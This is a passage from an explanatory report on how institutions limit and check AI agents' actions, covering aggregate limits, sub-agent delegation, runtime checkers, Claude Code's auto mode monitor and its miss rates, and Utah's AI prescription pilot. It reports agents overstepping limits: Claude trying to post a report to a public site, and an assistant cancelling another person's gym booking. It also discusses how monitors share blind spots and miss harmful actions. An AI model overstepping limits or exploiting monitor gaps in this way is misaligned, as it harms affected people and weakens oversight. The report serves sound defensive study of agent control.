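the sequence is inside if every step is inside its own envelope AND G(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ)

G stands for conditions on the sequence as a whole, such as the order of the steps, the total risk, and which steps require different people. In the paper's example, an employee may draft payment instructions and may also approve payments, but the company forbids anyone to do both for the same payment. Reviewing either step more closely on its own wouldn't reveal a violation, because each step is allowed by itself.

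A supervisor can also approve a sequence that contains steps the agent couldn't otherwise take. The approval expands the agent's envelope to include those steps, so the sequence still meets the requirement that every step be inside the envelope.

Pandey and colleagues tested how much it helps to add a condition on the whole sequence of actions. They gave an AI agent a calendar task in which the user had agreed to share only a limited amount of information. Each disclosure was permissible on its own, but together they could exceed the limit.

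| Safeguard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Check of each action against the purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Limit on total disclosure | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be chance. The total limit worked without blocking any of 120 runs on harmless versions of the task. A second model never exceeded the limit even with no safeguard, so the size of the problem depends on the model. An agency that relied on a model to stay within the limit would have to check again whenever it changed models.

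### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The nationwide permits show what can happen when a limit applies to each part of a project rather than to the whole. The Dakota Access Pipeline runs 1,172 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that the pipeline needed almost no federal permission. Domestic oil pipelines require no general approval, and 99% of the route crosses private land. The main exception was work in protected waters.

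The Corps authorized that work under Nationwide Permit 12, which covered pipeline construction that affected no more than half an acre at any one crossing. Corps regulations treat each separate crossing as a "single and complete project". The lawsuit concerned 204 sites, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*. At half an acre each, the limit would have allowed 102 acres of damage. An earlier pipeline, in a D.C. Circuit case (2015), had nearly 2,000 crossings under the same permit, so the limit would have allowed almost 1,000 acres of damage.

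The actual damage may have been far smaller. Dakota Access planned to drill beneath navigable waters instead of digging through them, and the Corps was considering 55 advance notices for particular parts of the work. But the half-acre limit did nothing to limit the total damage.

The Corps treated the crossings separately because it regulates only the crossings, and a company can usually reroute a pipeline around any one of them. But no route from North Dakota to Illinois avoids every river, so the pipeline does depend on the crossings taken together.

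Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines, Protests, and General Permits* contrasts a pipeline hundreds of miles long with a neighborhood electric line that needs one pole in a wetland. The part that needs a permit is small in both cases, but only the pipeline is a large project overall.

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation lies within half a mile of the route, asked the court to suspend the permits. The judge refused in September 2016. That decision concerned the Corps' duty to consult the tribe about historic sites, so it didn't settle whether a permit for minor works should cover such a large project.

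The 2026 permits keep the same approach. The law firm Sidley reports in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026) that "separate and distant" crossings may still qualify separately, and that the Corps declined to define the phrase. According to another firm, Spencer Fane, the Corps did clarify that developers can't add together the acreage limits of several permits for one project. Developers can still count one pipeline as hundreds of projects, however. The environmental group NRDC objects in *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* that the pipeline permit could still cover lines that cross hundreds of bodies of water.

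### Limits on totals, rates and combinations

If each action can do up to *L* in harm and agents may take *n* actions, the total harm can reach *n* × *L*. Suppose the benefits agency lets agents change a monthly payment by up to $60. With 18,500 adjustments a day, they could change payments by a total of $1.11 million a day without breaking the rule.

A limit on totals has to group actions according to the harm it is meant to prevent. To protect a claimant from repeated cuts, the agency must add up all the changes to that person's payment, whichever agent made them. To catch a thief who redirects 50 people's payments to one bank account, it must add up payments by destination.

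A limit on the rate of actions can help when one mistake affects thousands of people once each, which limits on each claimant's total would miss. Suppose half of the small adjustments are cuts, or about 385 an hour, and the agents must stop if they make 600 cuts in an hour. If they started misreading a form, then without the limit they would make 3,650 wrong cuts over four hours on top of the usual number. With it, they would stop after about 28 minutes and 420 wrong cuts, even if nobody had predicted the mistake. But if the wrong cuts replaced correct ones, the rate would look normal and the limit would miss them.

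Some combinations of actions are dangerous even in small numbers, such as a change of bank details followed by a payment increase. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a list of forbidden pairs of action types. It proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one listed pair and the system never lets an agent complete a listed pair. The guarantee therefore depends on the right pairs being on the list. It also covers only a single session, and a thief could change the bank details on Monday and claim an increase on Thursday. To prevent this, the agency would need to apply its forbidden pairs to the history of the account.

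The World Economic Forum's profile allows for spending caps, limits on cost per task and rate limits, but it presents them mainly as protection against runaway operating costs. Claimants are the people who most need protection from the agency's agents, so the limits should also take into account what claimants could lose.

### Authority passed on to sub-agents

An agent with a large job can create sub-agents to do parts of it. A limit of 200 adjustments per agent does little to restrict the total if one agent can create 100 sub-agents with the same limit.

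Blycha and colleagues explain that under an old common law rule, someone who acts for another may not pass on their authority without permission, because whoever appointed them chose to rely on their judgment. The rule doesn't apply to an AI agent, which isn't an agent in the legal sense. But they suggest that the reason behind the rule may apply with greater force, since an AI agent can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them.

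They propose that the authorizing document state, before any sub-agent exists, whether an agent may create sub-agents and for what purpose, how many it may create, whether those sub-agents may create more, how long each may act, and the most each may do or spend. Every sub-agent then receives a credential derived from its creator's.

Several proposals add that authority should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires a sub-agent's purpose, data, operations and destinations to all fall within its creator's. For example, an agent that summarizes confidential contracts may create a sub-agent to format the summary and return it to the user, but the system refuses if the agent tries to let the sub-agent send the summary to an outside web address. The World Economic Forum similarly limits a sub-agent to actions that both its own permissions and its creator's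 allow.

Narrowing each grant still doesn't limit the total. An agent with 200 adjustments left could give ten sub-agents 200 each, and none would have more than its creator. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the budgets of sub-agents working at the same time add up to no more than their creator has left. Blycha and colleagues likewise set ceilings for the whole group.

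A rule that different parties must draft and approve a payment can also fail if both parties are sub-agents created by the same agent. Blycha and colleagues forbid an agent from approving a request from a sub-agent it created. The agency should go further and treat an agent and all its sub-agents as one party whenever a rule requires two parties.

These designs are new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing authority at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, and warns against treating it as a settled consensus. Blycha and colleagues still plan to use simulations to measure how much their safeguards reduce unlawful acts.

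### An authorization for payment adjustments

The agency's first attempt at a written authorization might read:

> AI agents may adjust a claimant's monthly payment when the claimant's reported earnings change, if they apply the current payment rules and do not cut the payment by more than half. They must send all other adjustments to a caseworker.

This is much better than "agents may maintain accounts", but it still permits harmful changes. Three successive cuts of 40% would comply with it and reduce a $1,000 payment to $216. An agent could also apply new earnings to the past two years, which would barely change the next payment but leave the claimant thousands of dollars in debt. "Reported" doesn't specify who made the report, so one agent could copy a figure from an employer's database into the claimant's record and another could treat it as the claimant's own report. With no limit on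 increases, a thief who had changed a claimant's bank details could report a fall in earnings and collect the larger payment.

A second attempt closes those gaps:

> Until June 30, 2027, AI agents may change a claimant's monthly payment to reflect earnings that the claimant reported in the past 30 days through a verified account or on a signed form. The agent must read the original report, apply the payment rules in force, use only the information those rules require, and start the change with the next month's payment. It may not change payments for past months, create a debt, or suspend or close an account. Agents' combined changes may not lower a claimant's payment by more than half, or raise it by more than $300, in any 90 days. No agent may raise a payment within 30 days of a change to the claimant's bank details. If agents together make 600 cuts in any hour, they must stop making cuts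 until a manager lets them resume. Agents may pass this work to sub-agents only under these limits, and the sub-agents' changes count toward the same totals. Agents must send any other payment change, and any case in which a condition is in doubt, to a caseworker before acting.

Adding restrictions can send many legitimate actions to human review. For example, the agency might also bar the agents from changing a payment within 30 days of an address correction, since a thief could redirect a claimant's letters too. The agents correct 80,000 addresses a day, or 2.4 million in 30 days. If the agency had 20 million claimants and each correction concerned a different person, 12% of claimants would have a recent correction. About 2,220 more adjustments a day would go to caseworkers, and the agency would need 19 more reviewers, who would mostly handle cases where the claimant had just moved. Armesto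 and Kolb call an envelope that is too narrow for the risk *overclosure* and count it as a failure alongside unauthorized action.

The second version still permits some harm. A 45% cut every 91 days never breaks the 90-day limit, but four such cuts leave the claimant with less than a tenth of the original payment. The limit gives people time to notice the cuts but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. If the payment rules themselves are unlawful, as Robodebt's method was, agents will do harm even when they apply the rules perfectly and stay within their authorization.

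An honest mistake can also fall within the limits. Suppose the rules take 50 cents off a payment for each dollar earned, and a claimant who earned $90 types $900. A $1,000 payment falls by $450 when it should have fallen by $45. This cut would be allowed under limits that require a genuine and recent report, correct arithmetic, and a reduction of less than half.

A caseworker might question the extra zero and call to check. The authorization requires agents to send doubtful cases to a caseworker, but as written it leaves the agent making the change to decide whether a case is doubtful.

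## Checking each action by machine and sending exceptions to people

If a claimant types $900 instead of $90, something other than the agent needs to catch the mistake. The benefits agency can't have a person check every change, but it can put a separate program between the agents and the payment system. People approve the program's rule once, and the program applies it to each change before the change takes effect. It lets most changes through, refuses some and sends the rest to a caseworker.

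### One payment cut from start to finish

Suppose an agent wants to cut that claimant's payment from $1,000 to $550. The agency's program might handle the request in this order:

1. The agent proposes the cut. It can't write to the payment system itself, so it submits the account number, the old and new amounts, and the earnings report behind the change.
2. The program confirms that the request comes from an agent registered for payment adjustments.
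3. It looks for anything the agency has prohibited outright, such as creating a debt. If it finds a match, it refuses the request.
4. It compares the request with the written limits of the authorized class. The report must be recent and genuine, for example, and the arithmetic must follow the payment rules.
5. It adds the cut to the running totals, which include this claimant's cuts over 90 days and all the agents' cuts in the past hour.
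6. If everything passes, the cut goes ahead. If a limit fails or the program can't tell, a caseworker decides, and the payment stays at $1,000 in the meantime.

The program checks fixed prohibitions early because no later check could make a prohibited action acceptable. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for this kind of program, also includes a category of forbidden actions that the program blocks whatever the circumstances. The program checks running totals last so that requests that fail an earlier check don't use up any of the allowance.

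The claimant's mistaken cut passes every step because none of the agency's limits compares the new earnings with the old ones. The agency could add a rule that holds any report of more than five times the previous month's earnings. This would catch the extra zero, but it would also hold correct reports from some people who had found full-time work. Errico would have the program *defer* such an action, meaning suspend it until more information arrives. Since the cut wouldn't start until the next month, the agency could text the claimant to confirm the figure and involve a caseworker only if the claimant didn't answer.

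### Proving that an action has permission

The program also needs a reliable record of what people approved. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses signed records called mandates. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent drafts a mandate, and the user reads and approves it on a screen that the agent doesn't control. When the agent later tries to buy something, a verifier such as the merchant asks for the mandate and checks the purchase against it.

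An *open* mandate sets limits without naming a transaction. One example permits the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers from a named shop within an hour. When the agent finds a pair, it creates a *closed* mandate for that exact purchase and presents both mandates to the verifier. The verifier must treat any limit it doesn't recognize as failed, and may then ask for the user's direct approval. The verifier signs a receipt whether it accepts or rejects the purchase.

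At the agency, the written authorization would be the open mandate, and each account change would need a closed one. If an old payment system couldn't tell when a claimant's bank details had last changed, the rule about unrecognized limits would require it to reject every payment increase instead of ignoring the 30-day limit. That would be a nuisance, but the agency would learn immediately that it had written a limit its systems couldn't enforce.

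Under AP2, the agent narrows its own mandate after each receipt. This may be enough for buying one pair of sneakers, but the agency has many agents drawing on the same totals. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, proposes keeping the totals in one place. (The protocol is an individual's working draft for the internet's standards body, not an adopted standard.) A *decision point* holds the policy and the totals, and every program that carries out actions must query it first. It can permit an action, deny it, or return "propose", which means a person has to approve the action.

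The decision point reserves part of the budget before it permits an action, and the program that acts must report back afterwards. Suppose two agents propose at the same moment to cut the same $1,000 payment by $300 each. A check that counted only completed cuts would permit both, and the claimant would lose 60% of the payment. Because the decision point reserves $300 for one cut before it considers the other, it won't permit both.

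The decision point denies any request that it can't read or that no policy covers. Repeating a request returns the original answer without repeating the action, so a network fault can't cause a duplicate payment. An irreversible action always needs a person's approval.

These rules do nothing if an agent can reach the payment system some other way. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, so the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and couldn't restore it.

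Saha requires that every route to a controlled action be supervised, which is hard to arrange in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for documenting what a financial institution's agents may do, warns that institutions with older systems may struggle even to list every tool an agent can use. A benefits agency could easily have the same trouble.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

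Auto mode, the automated check that outperformed Anthropic's testers, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026.

Claude may read and search files without a check, and it may edit files inside the user's project without one because the user can review those edits later. These account for most actions. A separate AI model judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

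That model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the model to a bad decision, and the output of the agent's tools. When it left this material in, the check missed more overreach. When it removed the user's messages as well, the check missed less but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the design is that the model can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the number of a job it proposes to delete.

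The agency couldn't copy this exactly, because a model that received only the instruction to cut a payment to $550 couldn't confirm the claimant's earnings. But the model could fetch the original report from the agency's records, which would give it the evidence without the agent's interpretation.

Auto mode's check works in two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms. In Anthropic's test of an early version, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the overreach.

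The check should never approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own prohibitions that users can't override by asking.

When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. In one session at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to put it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

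The agency could suspend an agent in the same way after several refusals, since these suggest that something is wrong with the agent or the rule. It would also need to count refusals across all its agents. If a new form confused 3,000 agents and the program refused each one once, no agent would reach the limit.

### How many exceptions people can handle

A caseworker who spends 15 minutes on each exception can handle 24 a day. If the program escalates 0.5% of the agency's 100,000 daily changes, the agency needs 21 caseworkers to review the 500 exceptions. At 5%, it needs 209 caseworkers to review 5,000. Each extra percentage point requires about 42 more caseworkers.

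Very few of those cases will be harmful, even with a good check. The share depends on the harm rate, the catch rate, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless changes that the check flags:

harmful share of flagged cases = (harm rate × catch rate) ÷ (harm rate × catch rate + (1 − harm rate) × false alarm rate)

Suppose the check catches 89% of harmful changes and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It then flags about 9 harmful changes and 500 harmless ones a day, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged changes are harmful. The share is this low because harmless changes outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. For half of the flagged changes to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 1 in 11,000.

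This is still much better than reviewing everything. Each caseworker would see a harmful change about every two and a half working days, instead of every 83. We don't know whether that is often enough to keep people alert. If the caseworkers stopped only 13.6% of the harmful changes they saw, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop 1.2 a day, compared with 1.4 for the 834 reviewers in the original plan. The agency would save nearly all the labor but protect slightly fewer claimants, because the caseworkers would approve most of the harmful changes the check caught.

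Anthropic's two-stage design shows how much false alarms matter. The table applies the design's published rates to the agency, on the untested assumption that rates from programming would also hold for benefits.

| | First pass alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes flagged per day | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless changes flagged per day | 8,499 | 400 |
| Caseworkers needed | 355 | 18 |
| Flagged cases for each harmful one | 911 | 49 |

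The second stage lets through about one more harmful change a day but requires 337 fewer caseworkers. It may still protect more claimants overall if people read 400 cases a day more carefully than they would read 8,500.

A smaller share of flagged cases would be harmful if the agency already sends large payment adjustments and account closures to people, as in the earlier plan. That leaves 98,500 changes in the authorized class, three of them seriously harmful. With an 89% catch rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate, only about 1 flagged case in 185 would be harmful. The agency would need 21 caseworkers for the flagged cases, in addition to the 50 who handle large adjustments and closures.

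The agency can make the work easier by telling caseworkers why each case reached them. Saha requires the decision point to attach a reason to every answer. A caseworker who reads "earnings ten times last month's" knows what to check. If 40 cases arrive with the same unusual reason, one person should review them together. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, also advises organizations to audit human oversight regularly to make sure it still works.

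Some exceptions may not be worth a person's time. In The Business Times, Pan argues that a bank should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls, but accepts that some checkpoints may serve accountability even if people rarely intervene. If a rule at the agency had sent caseworkers 10,000 cases and they had corrected none, it would need that kind of justification.

### Preset limits in securities trading

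Stock markets already rely on automated checks. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking the orders first. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automated checks before orders go out. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. Nobody approves each order, but the broker must generally control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

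Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, was subject to this rule when its systems failed on August 1, 2012. A technician had left old code on one of the eight servers that sent its orders. That code split large orders into small ones and was supposed to stop once the small ones added up to the original order. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part that kept count of them and hadn't retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders.

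According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While staff were looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made the problem worse.

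The benefits agency could make each of these mistakes. Its rule that agents must stop after 600 cuts in an hour works only if a program enforces it, and that program should count the cuts itself rather than rely on the agents' figures. Someone also has to receive the alarm and have the authority to act on it, because the agents would make about 3,100 changes in 45 minutes.

### Singapore's framework for financial agents

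In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS wrote it with eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, as Boksic (2026) reports in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*.

SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four parts. The first confirms that the agent is on the institution's register before any other check runs. A repository holds the rules, which may come from regulations, company policy or a customer's own instructions. A "disposition engine" applies the rules to the proposed action and picks an outcome. A tamper-evident audit log records every decision.

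The engine can reach four outcomes, shown here with examples from the benefits agency:

| Outcome | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The action doesn't go ahead | An agent tries to create a debt |
| Escalate | A person decides | Reported earnings rise tenfold |
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A small adjustment within every limit |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, but the system flags it for monitoring | An adjustment based on a newly redesigned form |

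According to Fintech News Singapore, the "observe" outcome is useful when a single case seems harmless but a series of them might not be. It doesn't delay claimants, but it gives them no protection in the individual case, so it would be the wrong outcome for an account closure.

Institutions set the outcomes based on five factors: whether they can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The agency's existing limits cover most of these but not how unusual a change is, which is why the $900 report got through. An institution can judge how unusual an action is only if it knows what is normal. Boksic, who makes this point, writes for a company that sells software to monitor such traffic, but the point holds whoever supplies the records.

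The MAS paper also criticizes how institutions escalate cases now. It says an escalation is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record of what anyone did about it. Knight's 97 emails were an early example.

Under SAFR, the agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence, whereas Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's explanation from its check. SAFR's record makes the case easier for a caseworker to understand, but the MAS paper acknowledges that someone who subverts an agent could produce a false but internally consistent record. The agency could get the benefits of both approaches by showing the explanation to caseworkers while its program worked from the agency's own records.

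Unlike the Market Access Rule, SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR isn't regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and doesn't indicate what future guidance will require. Institutions that want such a checkpoint have to build or buy it. Rajah & Tann Asia lists payments, wealth management and client work among the areas where institutions have already applied it.

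### Whether the checker only moves the trust problem

An agency that doesn't trust its agents to judge their own actions has to trust the program that checks them. If that program uses an AI model, it may make the same mistakes as the agents. If the program's errors were independent of the agents' and it missed 11% of harmful changes, it would let through about one of the agency's 10 harmful changes each day. But if the agents and the checking model both misread a date on a form, all 10 could go through.

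Anthropic's results don't rule out a blind spot shared by the agent and the model checking it. In the early version, both models belonged to the Claude family. The check missed 17% of real overreach, which might reflect a shared blind spot, but this figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The later 89% catch rate came from commands that researchers had planted, so it doesn't show how well the check catches Claude's own mistakes.

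In adversarial testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the test cases were synthetic. Versions of the same product had miss rates of 7%, 11% and 17%, which shows how much the measured rate depends on the test. None of these figures comes from benefits work, so the agency would have to measure its own miss rate.

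Even so, a checker is easier to test than a busy agent or a tired person. Fixed prohibitions and running totals are ordinary software, so a tester can confirm that the program allows a cut of 49% and blocks one of 51%. The agency can also run a checking model on the same thousand cases before every update, a repetition that would bore a human reviewer.

The agency can also limit how much it relies on the model. Fixed rules should decide anything that depends only on a date or an amount. The model should be able to block a change that the rules allow, but never approve one that they forbid. A model error could then delay a correct payment or fail to catch a bad one, but it couldn't expand the range of authorized changes.

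Machine checks still depend on someone being trustworthy. Under AP2, the verifier relies either on whoever issued the user's credential or on the company that provides the agent, and that company must keep its signing key where the agent can't use it. Saha admits that his protocol can't stop a program that asks permission for one action and then performs another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that a defect in a common platform undermines every deployment that depends on it, so a checker shared by many organizations adds a further risk.

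Outsiders also can't see what limits a checker enforces unless the institution publishes them in a form they can examine. *Agent Reliability Profiles* proposes a document for this, with three levels of evidence: the institution's own statement, its own tests, and tests by an independent assessor. Its sponsors hope testing will turn up surprises, such as controls that exist on paper but that nobody has switched on, like Knight's $2 million cap.

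The people who can change the checker may endanger claimants more than the checker does. A manager with too few caseworkers could shorten the queue by holding only reports of earnings more than 20 times the previous month's, and the $900 mistake would go through again. Someone outside the department that runs the agents should therefore have to approve any loosening of the rules. That person would need more than the figures on refusals and escalations, because a harmful action that the check wrongly allows is recorded the same way as a correct one.

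## Moving from full review to standing approval, and sampling afterwards

Someone has to review changes the agents have already made to find harmful ones that the benefits agency's automated check let through. Before the agency relies on these later reviews, it has to decide when it knows enough about its agents to stop reviewing every change in advance. Utah has a contract for an AI system that renews prescriptions, and it includes a schedule for making this shift.

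### Utah's list of drugs

Utah law lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend such rules for companies that want to test AI products. Doctronic, a telehealth company, asked to automate prescription renewals. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month contract with the office and the state's licensing division, and the system was live by early January 2026.

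The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the authorization to a closed list of 192 drugs. Despite its title, the agreement is fully signed. The AI may renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it, but it may not start a new prescription or change a treatment plan. Controlled substances are excluded, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also excludes ADHD medications and injectables.

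A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The AI searches Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, for a more recent one. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
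4. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests.
5. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI sends it to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

In Utah, the AI must escalate any case that falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one. This is better than the benefits agency's authorization for payment adjustments, which left the agent alone to decide whether a case was in doubt.

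The list is less cautious than it sounds, because it includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, as well as vitamin E and a dental fluoride. Biber and Ruhl would expect a regulator to set different terms for drugs whose risks differ this much, but the contract applies the same review schedule to all of them.

### Three phases of review

The contract's safety plan reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

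| Phase | Whose renewals | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the AI has issued the renewal |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals, once a month |

In phase three, physicians also analyze escalated cases every quarter and the whole system's performance once a year.

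News reports have described the first threshold differently. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which cites Politico, physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The contract sets the threshold at 250 patients in both places where it gives the number, although the office's director may amend the plan in writing, so practice could differ. The drug list has nine classes, so the reported version would require 2,250 reviews. Under the contract's version, each of the 192 drugs would average 1.3 patients if everyone renewed one prescription. Physicians would probably review many renewals for common blood pressure pills and might review none for flecainide.

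Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase two. This also conflicts with the contract, which requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

A more serious gap is that the contract sets no pass marks for its benchmarks. Phase one measures how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The plan doesn't specify what rate of agreement is good enough, so Doctronic and the state could look at the same figures and disagree about whether to move on. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since become stricter about disclosure, and in its *Regulatory Relief Process* it expects companies to publish the date of each move between phases and the results that triggered it. The public can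 then judge the decision, but there is still no standard set in advance.

Doctronic has a commercial reason to leave phase one, because its renewal fee pays for very little of a doctor's time. It charged $4 a renewal at launch, according to Becker's, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians.

### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians found 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to:

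| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalated to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 |

These physicians were clearly reading the cases, since they questioned nearly 10% of the recommendations. Users of Claude Code, by comparison, refuse about 3% of permission prompts. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, the company whose product they were grading. The state has started an independent evaluation.

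A second physician reviewed the recommendations the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Asking for a second opinion only after a "no" can raise that figure but not lower it. A fairer test would also give a second physician some of the cases the first had approved.

Physicians often disagree with one another, so the AI needn't match every one of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is good evidence that the AI's ordinary judgment resembles theirs, but weak evidence that it avoids rare, dangerous mistakes. If it made such a mistake in 1 renewal in 1,000, agreement would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice among ordinary differences of opinion.

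Reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, it and the physician could reach the same wrong answer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines this problem and considers whether the AI should have access to patients' records from their regular doctors. The state's presentation lists better requirements for such records among its improvements to the pilot.

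About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office reported that disagreements between the AI and physicians had carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk." An outside team that tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, though the office thought they posed little danger to typical users. The office didn't yet have solid evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

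### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical board, which advises the state on the practice of medicine, learned about the pilot after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about whether the dose is still right, whether the drug now interacts with another, and whether it still works. Without that decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

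The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that many of their suggestions went into it. Because a physician still reviewed every refill in phase one, the state considered the pilot safe and saw no reason to stop it. The state promised that phase two would begin only after the AI had proved consistently safe, and reminded the board that its role was advisory.

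This answers the charge that patients were in danger in April, but not the board's main argument, which is about what happens when physicians stop reviewing each refill. If each refill needs a doctor's judgment, phase three is unsafe however well phase one goes. Doctronic's reply is in its original proposal, which says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The AI may therefore ask more questions than a busy doctor would. Settling the matter would require comparing patient outcomes under each system, which agreement rates don't measure.

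The American College of Physicians sided with the board and urged it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe and effective.

The board's complaint that it had been left out was harder to dismiss. Alan Smith, its chair, told the Associated Press that the state's message was "no, you don't have a say in it." ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five-member body overseeing the pilot consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

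Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, although Doctronic had said in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the program but dropped two drugs from the list. Neither HealthDay nor KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) mentions a move to phase two.

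The dispute changed how Utah approves later pilots. In October, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for its first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% every month. Nolla met the medical board before launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Two other companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. The state has also set up a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. These changes fix the weakest parts of the Doctronic arrangement, which were who did the grading and who decided when to move to the next stage.

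### What a clean trial proves

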